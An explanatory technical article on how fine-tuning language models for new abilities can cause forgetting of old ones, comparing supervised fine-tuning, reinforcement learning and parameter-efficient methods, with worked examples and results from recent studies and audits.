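# Does training a language model for one ability cost it others? Trade-offs and the limits of fine-tuning

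## What fine-tuning changes in a model, and what a trade-off is

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further on a chosen objective. Developers of large language models use it to turn a network that only continues text into one that answers questions, solves mathematics problems, writes code, operates software tools and refuses dangerous requests. These abilities all depend on the same set of numbers, the model's weights. Every round of training changes those weights, so training for one ability can damage another. People often use the word "trade-off" without distinguishing how often this happens in language models, why it happens, and how much of the damage a better method would avoid.

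In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the seventeen addition facts that involve a one, and then on the seventeen that involve a two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of training on the twos, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference and suspected that the cause was the single set of shared weights that also lets a network generalise.

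### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts those probabilities using a very large body of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the training program looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is close to zero if the model gave the right token nearly all the probability and large if it gave it almost none. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each weight in the model, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. It moves every weight a small distance against the gradient and goes on to the next batch of text.

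Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model already contained the fact, and post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, changed what the model does with it.

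Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. Human writers or a stronger model prepare prompts with good answers. The training program computes the probability the model gives to each token of the prepared answer, then adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. The model doesn't write anything itself during this process. Tülu 3 used about a million such examples.

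In reinforcement learning (RL) the model does the writing:

1. The model produces several answers to a prompt.
2. A reward scores each one. For mathematics or code the reward can be a program that compares the final number with the known solution or runs tests. For qualities that no program can check, developers train a second network, a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers.
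3. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers that beat a baseline, such as the average score, and lowers it for the rest.
4. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Training text is called on-policy when the model being trained has just produced it. Ordinary SFT data is not on-policy, because someone else wrote it.

These stages can change a model's scores substantially. Lambert reports that a revised post-training recipe for a small model, OLMoE Instruct, raised its average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 with most of the pretraining unchanged. He has argued for an "elicitation" view, that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, though he now thinks this fits light recipes better than the compute-heavy ones at the leading laboratories. If training can make a latent ability more likely to appear, it can presumably also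 make an ability less likely to appear, so we can't tell from a low score alone whether the model has lost the ability or has only become less likely to show it.

### KL divergence: how far the outputs have moved

A reward is usually an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model that chases it too hard can end up repeating itself, switching languages or setting out readable mathematics with badly wrong answers. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model departs from its starting point. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same possible outputs, it is

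$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts probability where Q puts little. Suppose the original model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the fine-tuned model answers "yes" 90% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the divergence of the new model from the original is about 0.37, while the divergence of the original from the new is about 0.51. Because these values differ, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, although practitioners often call it one. A real prompt has too many possible answers to sum over, so in practice one samples answers from the new model and averages the new model's log-probability for each answer minus the original model's.

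The number measures how much a model's outputs have changed on a chosen set of prompts, not whether the change was good. A model's outputs must change for it to learn a new skill. The choice of prompts also matters, because the outputs may change a great deal on legal questions but not at all on poetry.

The choice of direction matters as well, because SFT and RL correspond to different ones. In the derivation that Lambert sets out, lowering the SFT loss amounts to lowering the divergence of the example answers' distribution from the model's, with the samples coming from the examples. RL with a KL penalty lowers the divergence of the model from an ideal target, with the samples coming from the model. That target has a simple form:

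$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then a model that starts out right 10% of the time has a target of being right about 45% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ raises the target and lets the model drift further from the starting model. An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

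### Forgetting, negative transfer and gradient interference

People use these terms loosely to mean that training a model for one ability made it worse at another. Each term involves a different comparison, and a model can show one of these effects without the others.

Forgetting is the loss, during later training, of an ability the model had before. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, measure it in networks trained on one task after another. For each earlier task, they take the network's accuracy at the end of all training and subtract its accuracy just after it finished training on that task. They average these differences and call the result backward transfer. A large negative value indicates forgetting, and a positive value means that training on later tasks improved performance on earlier ones.

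An average score can hide changes in individual answers. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly both before and after training may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compares results question by question. A question answered correctly before training and wrongly after it counts as forgetting, and the reverse counts as backward transfer. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, define forgetting more broadly than it is used here, as any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, its default behaviour or its reliability in carrying out instructions. Their division is useful because what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows a required format may each change while the others stay the same. For example,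 shorter answers may reflect a new default rather than a lost ability, and a prompt that asks for detail would show which.

Measuring negative transfer means comparing two training runs rather than one model at two moments. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define it for a fixed training algorithm: run the algorithm on task A's data alone, run it again with task B's data added, and test both models on A. If the second model does worse, B's data caused negative transfer. They use the same algorithm in both runs because a comparison with the best conceivable A-only model would blame B's data for the algorithm's faults. Under their definition, the effect also depends on how much labelled data A has. With none, the baseline is so weak that almost any added data helps, while with plenty, even data from a slightly different task can hurt.

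Negative transfer can occur even if no ability gets worse over time. A model trained on mathematics and law together may improve at mathematics throughout training and still end up worse at it than a model trained on mathematics alone.

Gradient interference is measured at a single training update. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, multiply the loss gradients for two examples entry by entry and add up the products. If this inner product is positive, a small gradient step that improves the model on one example also improves it on the other, and if it is negative, the step makes the model worse on the other. The relation is symmetric, but it can change from one step to the next, so counting interfering updates cannot replace testing the finished model.

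### What an update for one task does to the loss on another

Suppose a model has trained on task A, and training on task B then shifts its weights by a displacement $\delta$. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, split the resulting change in A's loss into two terms:

$$\Delta L_A = g_A\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\bar\kappa_A\,\|\delta\|^2.$$

The first term is the gradient of A's loss, taken before the shift, times the displacement. In the second term, $\|\delta\|$ is the length of the displacement and $\bar\kappa_A$ is the curvature of A's loss in that direction, averaged along the path with more weight on its beginning. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes, so it is high in a narrow ravine and low on a plain. The equation is exact for a smooth loss.

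After a small step for B alone with learning rate $\eta$, the displacement is $-\eta g_B$, and the first term becomes $-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B$. A negative inner product therefore means a rise in A's loss. To compare directions regardless of size, one divides by the lengths of the gradients and gets the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_A,g_B)=\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}.$$

It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

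A model with two weights is enough to see this at work. Let the gradients be A = (3, 1) and B = (−1, 2). Their inner product is −3 + 2 = −1 and their cosine about −0.14, a mild conflict. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first term gives these changes in loss:

| Update | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Step for A alone | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Step for B alone | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Joint step for A and B | −0.9 | −0.4 |
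| Step for B with the conflicting part removed | 0 | −0.49 |

The step for B alone raises A's loss by 0.1, which is a small case of forgetting. The joint step has the same gradient conflict, but A's loss falls by 0.9. A step for A alone would have lowered it by 1.0, so the joint step shows slight negative transfer but no forgetting. The last row uses a correction common to several methods, which subtracts from B's gradient the part that points against A's. This leaves (−0.7, 2.1), which is perpendicular to A's gradient. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) shows that such a projection removes forgetting to first order on every task whose gradient the method has stored. In this example, it reduces B's progress by one fiftieth.

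A negative cosine is therefore weak evidence of a serious trade-off. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative, but they also point out that following the average gradient still lowers the combined loss. They expect real damage when conflict coincides with very unequal gradients and high curvature. The example shows the effect of unequal size. If B's gradient is ten times as long but points in the same direction, the joint step leaves A's loss unchanged. If it is twenty times as long, A's loss rises by 1.0. The cosine stays at −0.14 throughout, which is why *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) uses the inner product to measure practical interference and the cosine only to compare directions.

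Curvature can make training on B harm A even when their gradients don't conflict. Suppose training on A has reached its optimum, where A's gradient is zero. The first term of the formula is then zero for every update, and the cosine is undefined. Now let training on B move the weights by 0.1. Along a direction where A's loss has curvature 100, this raises A's loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Along a direction of curvature 1, the same distance raises it by only 0.005. The increase also grows with the square of the distance, so a shift of 0.2 along the first direction would raise A's loss by 2.0.

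French described the same hazard in 1999 as "weight cliffs", places where a small change to the weights wrecks earlier learning. It also occurs in larger networks. In a four-billion-parameter language model, Ding and colleagues found that the gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly perpendicular overall, yet later training on question answering damaged the model's performance in mathematics.

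### Three things that "a trade-off" can mean

In the strictest sense, a trade-off means that no setting of the weights gives both abilities in full. A small network might lack the capacity for both. The two objectives might also require different responses to the same input, in which case more capacity doesn't help, and the model needs a cue indicating which response is wanted. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato provide this cue by giving their networks a label for the current task with each input. In a language model, the prompt can contain the cue if the user or developer includes it.

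In a looser sense, a trade-off can mean that good weights for both abilities exist, but the training method fails to reach them, or reaches them and then moves away. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato showed this with a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits in twenty tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different fixed angle. When they shuffled the examples from all tasks together, the network's average accuracy was 83% after one pass through the data and 89% after five, which shows that it could learn all twenty tasks. When they trained the same network on the tasks in sequence, average accuracy was 53% after one pass per task and 43% after five, so training longer on each new task lowered overall accuracy. Their own method also trained on the tasks in sequence, but it stored a few examples from earlier tasks and corrected any update that would have raised the loss on them. It reached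 86% after one pass and 89% after five.

The experiment also divided the hidden units among separate small networks, one for each task. These networks forgot nothing but reached only 56% to 67%. Sharing weights exposes tasks to interference, but it also lets learning one task improve performance on another. Riemer and colleagues put this connection at the centre of their account.

The third possibility, which has little to do with interference, is that developers put most of their limited staff, data and computing time into code. The model's prose may then not improve, or may fall behind that of a rival whose developers gave prose more attention. Users would describe this as a trade-off between code and writing. That may be true of how the developers divided their resources, but if the same run without the coding data would have produced equally flat prose, training on code did not make the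 network worse at writing.

Different experiments test each of these. Researchers can test for a limit in the weights by training one model on both abilities together, using the best known methods, and comparing it with models of the same size trained on each alone. If the single model matches both specialists, that disproves the limit for that size and pair of abilities, but if it falls short, a better method might still succeed. Repeating the comparison with larger models helps distinguish a shortage of room in the weights from a contradiction between objectives, because only the shortage should ease as models grow.

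Researchers can test whether the training method is responsible for a loss by keeping the model and data fixed and changing only the order or the algorithm, as in the digit experiment. Relearning speed also provides evidence. French describes how Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks that seemed to have lost everything and found that many recovered the old associations very quickly, which suggests that much of the earlier learning was still in the weights. Later work found cases where less of it remained, so relearning speed has to be checked in each case. If an old ability returns after a little retraining and the newer one survives, this suggests that the loss was not due to a lack of capacity.

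Developers can test whether lack of effort explains a weak ability by adding data and training time for it and checking whether the favoured ability gets worse. If prose improves and code does not get worse, the developer had trained too little on prose, and the network was not the obstacle. Outsiders can rarely run this test on commercial models. Two successive releases may differ in base model, data and reward at once, and, as Lambert notes, the makers of the most complex models have not published their full training process. The alignment tax, the ability a model loses when developers train it to be helpful, honest or safe, could in principle come from any of the three sources, and a drop in a benchmark score between releases does not identify which.

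## Learning one new task by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. They taught each task by both SFT and RL, then tested the copies' other abilities.

Both methods used the same prompts but trained on different answers. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right result. In RL, the model's own answers received a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The RL algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), whose baseline is the average reward of the answers sampled for the same prompt. The researchers omitted the usual KL penalty.

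Comparing a single run of each method would prove little, because training harder on the new task usually weakens other abilities more. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples per update) and other settings. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its performance on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. For each method, they drew a curve through the models that few or no others beat on both measures. The gap between the two curves at a given new-task accuracy is how much more the model forgets under one method than the other.

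The RL curve was almost flat, while the SFT curve fell, most steeply for mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss elsewhere. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old abilities at moderate accuracy on the new task, but lost them quickly as accuracy rose further. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed the same difference between RL and SFT when tested on opening and closing drawers. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

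### KL divergence on the new task as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The search required hundreds of training runs, which would be too expensive with a language model, so they used a small three-layer network that learned to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

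The parity rule matters because it gives the task many equally good solutions, as in most language tasks. RL rewarded any label of the right parity. SFT needed a specific label for each example, so the researchers tried two arbitrary schemes. One labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and the other randomly chose 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved partway through training.

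When they plotted the loss on clothing against the KL divergence of the starting network from the fine-tuned one, measured on the digits, the runs from all methods fell along one curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The divergence in the opposite direction gave an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved gave only 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the network's internal activations gave 0.52 to 0.55.

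The R² of 0.96 is for the small image network. In the language-model experiments, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in estimating the divergence and the accuracy, which is plausible but hard to verify from the fit alone.

If the relation holds, it is useful because a developer can measure the divergence on the new task's prompts without any data from the old tasks. It is also odd, because nothing in the definition of KL divergence implies that a change in a network's answers about digits should predict what happens to its answers about clothing. One clue is that the individual updates that moved the digit outputs furthest also tended to point in a direction that raised the loss on clothing, which is gradient interference. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still can't explain the relation.

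### Why reinforcement learning tends towards a nearby solution

RL without a KL penalty could in principle end up anywhere that earns the reward. The argument that it tends to stay close starts with a single prompt. Let $p$ be the model's current distribution over answers, $S$ the set of right answers and $p(S)$ the probability that the model gives one of them. Suppose one samples answers from the model and throws away the wrong ones. What remains follows the distribution $p(\cdot\mid S)$, which keeps the right answers in their old proportions and scales them up to a total of 1. For any other distribution $q$ that contains only right answers,

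$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the term before it is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$. So discarding the wrong answers gives the perfect-scoring distribution closest to the current model.

A policy-gradient update, the kind RL uses here, moves the model a little towards this distribution. The model then samples again, and the next update moves it towards the perfect-scoring distribution closest to the updated model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this process converges to the solution with the smallest divergence from the starting model. This preference for the closest solution is the "razor" of the paper's title. The proof assumes that the set of distributions the model can represent has a convenient geometric shape, which is generally not true of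 neural networks, so for real models it explains a tendency but does not guarantee it.

In the digit task, equally accurate solutions can diverge from the starting network by very different amounts. Suppose the starting network, given an image of a 4, assigns each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04, so it is right 80% of the time. Dropping the odd labels leaves 0.2 on each even one, at a divergence of log(0.2/0.16), or about 0.22, from the start. Always answering 0 gives a divergence of log(1/0.16), about 1.83, and an equal split between 0 and 4 gives 1.14. All three solutions are always right, and SFT trains the network toward whichever one the person preparing the labels chose.

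This suggests that SFT would do well with better-chosen labels. For every image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct label distribution closest to the starting network's and drew SFT labels from it. This version of SFT forgot less than RL did and had the best trade-off of any method they tried. They also ran SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL, and this matched RL's trade-off. Both results suggest that the answers in the training data caused the damage, since the SFT loss was the same as before. However, developers can't calculate the ideal answers this way for a real language task, because there are too many possible texts.

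RL also differs from SFT in lowering the probability of wrong answers. An experiment on the chemistry questions tested whether this mattered by comparing training with an on-policy method that used only right answers and an off-policy method that used both right and wrong ones. The on-policy method behaved like GRPO and the off-policy one like SFT.

### Where the relation becomes less regular

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main contrast on four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Their new tasks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit; and Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles. For SFT, they used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After SFT on MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.1 points higher on MMLU and 38.5 points lower on average on the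 other tasks. GRPO raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. Neither the KL penalty nor GRPO's way of comparing rewards explained RL's advantage, since RL without them usually caused about as little forgetting.

Chen and colleagues' results fit the KL account less well. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forgetting and the divergence on the new task was 0.52, so a straight line would account for roughly a quarter of the variation (R² ≈ 0.27). The comparison with Shenfeld and colleagues' 0.71 is loose, because that figure comes from a quadratic fit and a single language model, and Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence from only 100 examples. But some of the exceptions occur within one model and task. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on MMLU, SFT on its own earlier answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger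 model's answers gave a divergence of 9.2 and a smaller loss of 11.9 points.

SFT can cause forgetting even when the training data are the model's own earlier answers. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model and trained it on the correct ones. When the new task was MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks. By the argument above, SFT should have done little harm here, because the correct answers are samples from the closest perfect-scoring distribution. One likely reason for the loss is that repeated training on a small fixed sample makes those exact answers far more probable than they were in that distribution. In some support of this, SFT reached similar accuracy with little or no forgetting when the model wrote a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass through the data. This also takes less compute than RL, which needs new answers at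 every step.

RL can also cause forgetting. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues represented a model's outputs as two bell curves, one for its old knowledge and one for the new task. RL moved the new-task curve to its target and left the other almost unchanged, while SFT drew probability away from the old knowledge. As the target moved further away, however, RL began to damage the old curve as well. When they used a single bell curve, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. A language model surely resembles several curves more than one, but in the simulation RL's advantage depended on what the model could already do.

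Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined the model used in *RL's Razor*, again with science questions as the new task. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. By replacing the activity of individual heads with activity from an altered question, they identified the set of heads, or circuit, that determined the model's answer. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads. About 52% of them still belonged to the circuit after SFT, compared with 68% after RL, but RL improved more slowly on the new task. The two methods preserved similar shares of the circuit when new-task accuracy was low, and the difference grew as accuracy rose.

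In this study, the RL model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model did, even though its outputs had diverged further from the starting model. This doesn't directly contradict the KL account, because the researchers measured divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' claim concerns divergence on the new one. The researchers also started the RL run from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. Because of this, and because they tested only one small model, the circuit result is suggestive at most.

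### Whether changing fewer parameters avoids the loss

If forgetting comes from changing shared weights, an obvious remedy is to change fewer of them. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning does this, mainly to save memory. Its best-known form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA trains 64,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains 16 million.

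*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with ten such methods. The general score in the table is Qwen 2.5 7B's average on instruction following, factual questions and reasoning after SFT on mathematics.

| Method | Trained parameters | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 50.6 | 34.2 |
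| LoRA, rank 8 | 20 million | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Orthogonal fine-tuning | 18 million | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| VeRA | 1.4 million | 39.4 | 47.3 |

With LoRA of rank 8, which trained about 0.3% of the parameters, the model still lost nearly eight points of general ability and made half the gain in mathematics. At rank 16, it lost almost as much as with full fine-tuning and learned less. VeRA, which trains only a few scaling numbers, preserved general ability here because the model learned little. When used for medicine, VeRA lowered the model's medical score from 46.4 to 28.5. On a smaller Llama model, LoRA of rank 8 did worse than full fine-tuning on both measures. General ability fell from 53.0 to 36.6, and mathematics from 27.8 to 24.1.

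How a method changed the weights mattered more than how many parameters it trained. Orthogonal fine-tuning multiplies the weight matrices by rotations, which preserve lengths and angles, and it had the best balance between learning and forgetting while training about as many parameters as LoRA. Huang and colleagues found that forgetting was associated with distortion of the model's internal representations, measured by how much the similarities between inputs had changed. Rotating all the representations together does not change these similarities. Even so, orthogonal fine-tuning lost about 12 points of general ability on the Llama model.

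Switching from SFT to RL made a larger difference than any of these choices. When trained on mathematics with GRPO, the Qwen model scored 47.6 with full fine-tuning and 46.9 with LoRA, and its general ability improved slightly in both cases. On the medical questions, however, full fine-tuning with GRPO produced no improvement, and it reduced general ability by 3.8 points.

Huang and colleagues also tried undoing part of the training by scaling the finished orthogonal model's update to 0.4 of its full strength. The mathematics score rose from 46.9 to 48.1, and the general score rose from 44.4 to 47.5, slightly above its value before training. Choosing the best of several strengths after testing them overstates the gain, but a simple rule for scaling each layer gave 47.2 and 46.7 without a search. The final SFT model had therefore changed more than it needed to. Stopping the training early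 did not help as much, because the models saved along the way had a worse balance between the two scores than the scaled-back final model.

### Smaller steps and surprising tokens

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, tested this by running SFT on three models of three to four billion parameters. They trained the models on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations based on patient notes, then tested them on instruction following, school mathematics and programming. With a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the models' average MedCalc score was 53.4% instead of 55.8%, but their average on the general tests was 69.2% instead of 38.1%. For one of the three, Gemma 3 4B, the lower rate gave better results on both, with a slightly higher MedCalc score and a general score of 67% instead of 27%.

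Lin and colleagues derived a bound that helps explain this. For a required improvement $\Delta$ on the new task and a step size $\lambda$, the rise in loss on general text is at most

$$k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda,$$

where the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so the bound allows some loss even with tiny steps. Both constants grow with the size of the updates that come from tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Most tokens in the MedCalc answers were easy for the models, and the hard ones tended to be specialist facts, such as a conversion factor between drugs, or wording unlike the model's own.

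Their method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), therefore gives less weight to surprising tokens. It multiplies the loss $\ell$ of each token by $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the median loss in the current batch, and sets a minimum weight so that no token drops out. A token with the median loss gets a weight of about 0.37, and one with five times that loss gets less than 0.01 unless the minimum applies. As the model learns, hard tokens become easier and their weights rise.

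At the higher learning rate, TALR raised the general average from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the MedCalc average by 1.7 points. But ordinary SFT at the lower rate scored 19 points higher than this on the general average and less than one point lower on MedCalc. Adding TALR at the lower rate raised the general average by another 2.5 points but lowered MedCalc by 3.3. The reweighting is therefore most useful to a developer who needs a high learning rate for some other reason. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (2026) limits the influence of unlikely tokens by clipping and reports 11.54% less forgetting than standard SFT.

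Lin and colleagues conclude that no method they tried removed the trade-off completely. Their evidence covers only small models and two specialist datasets.

### How much of the loss belongs to the method

The learning-rate result raises a doubt about the comparisons between SFT and RL, because a badly chosen rate could make SFT look worse than it is. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran four of Chen and colleagues' settings. They first used the SFT learning rates from the published training script, then changed only the learning rate and batch size. Each cell gives the change in points on the new task, followed by the average change on the other tasks.

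| Model and new task | SFT, first settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.34 / −33.00 | +12.13 / +0.55 | +11.95 / −1.22 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.56 / −25.92 | +18.16 / −1.60 | +21.39 / −1.97 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.32 / −24.00 | +6.23 / −2.72 | +8.65 / −0.09 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.25 / −20.77 | +24.61 / −3.88 | +21.60 / −0.26 |

Retuning removed between 81% and all of the loss. On MMLU, the retuned models also learned more, so the earlier loss had brought no benefit. On IFEval, they gained 1.6 and 4.4 points less than before. Chen and colleagues had concluded from their own runs that a lower learning rate could not reach the same accuracy on the new task, but these results contradict that for MMLU. RL still has an advantage on the one-billion-parameter model, where it lost almost nothing and SFT lost three or four points.

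The retuning doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, whose SFT runs already covered a range of learning rates and batch sizes. Even so, the findings are hard to reconcile. Joshi and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen 2.5 7B on the same set of chemistry questions, with a learning rate and batch size that Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried, and the model gained 34.6 points with only 1.4 points of forgetting. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in a later paper from Shenfeld's group, and could not find out why.

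Developers who tune only for accuracy on the new task are unlikely to find the harmless settings. Two settings may score within a point of each other on that task even though one has badly damaged the model's programming ability. Joshi and colleagues found no warning of this damage in the training loss or in the distance the weights had moved. A small set of old tasks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, was enough to select the same settings as their full suite of nine categories.

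The drop in scores may also overstate how much knowledge the model has lost. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tasks where the model writes an answer, but by only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 8B's win rate on a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on the arithmetic puzzles. A model fine-tuned only on puzzles may answer everything as if it were a puzzle, which would be a change in default behaviour as much as a loss of ability.

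Joshi and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the best sum of new and old abilities. With those settings, training on American bar exam questions caused the largest loss of old abilities. SFT gained 23.3 points on the new task and lost 9.9 on old abilities. An on-policy alternative, in which a copy of the model that has seen the example answer guides the model's own attempts, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. It cut the loss in mathematics from about 19 points to 2, so most of that loss came from the training method. Instruction following fell by about 23 points with both methods, but neither had any general instruction-following examples to train on, so this loss does not show that a model must give up instruction following to learn law.

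## Audits of many models: how often post-training loses earlier abilities

In controlled experiments, researchers choose the data, the new task and the learning rate, and much of the forgetting can disappear if they choose differently. These experiments show what a training method can do to a model, but not how often post-training damages the models developers release. Estimating that requires giving the same tests to many released models and the versions they started from. Harmon did this with about thirty pairs of open models and nearly a hundred sets of questions.

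### Counting losses and gains question by question

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model answers 70 of them correctly both before and after training. The individual answers might look like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 56 | 14 |
| Wrong before | 14 | 16 |

The average score is unchanged, but by Harmon's question-by-question count, forgetting (correct answers lost) and backward transfer (correct answers gained) are both 14%. The 14 new answers don't help someone who relied on the model for one of the 14 it lost.

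Some of these changes are luck. To correct for it, Harmon assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. With four options, random picking gives one right answer for every three wrong ones, so 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky ones. A lucky answer looks like forgetting if the model misses the question later. For accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, the share of questions expected to change this way is

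$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}).$$

In the example this is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, which leaves 11% as forgetting. The same correction applies to the gains.

The correction is probably too small. If the model had learned and forgotten nothing, and guessed again on the 40 questions it didn't know, about 7.5 of them would go from right to wrong, not 3, so a few points of the measured forgetting may be noise. Two of Harmon's results suggest that the distortion is limited. A stricter count, using only questions where repeated runs agreed, gave much the same pattern. And INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that its RL training seems to have left almost unchanged, lost only 1.3% and gained 1.4%.

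### What the models lost and gained

Harmon's full results cover 31 comparisons. The percentages below are shares of all questions, averaged over subjects and corrected for guessing.

| Kind of training | Lost | Gained | Gained more than they lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% | 0 of 5 |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% | 5 of 9 |
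| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% | 4 of 5 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% | 3 of 7 |

Every model lost some correct answers. The loss was below 10% in 22 of the 31 comparisons, between 10% and 20% in seven, and higher in two. Gains exceeded losses in 17, sometimes by less than a point. The audit therefore supports the claim that post-training reliably loses some correct answers, but not that it reliably leaves a model worse overall. However, 28 of the 31 comparisons start from a Qwen model, so these rates describe the Qwen family more than language models in general.

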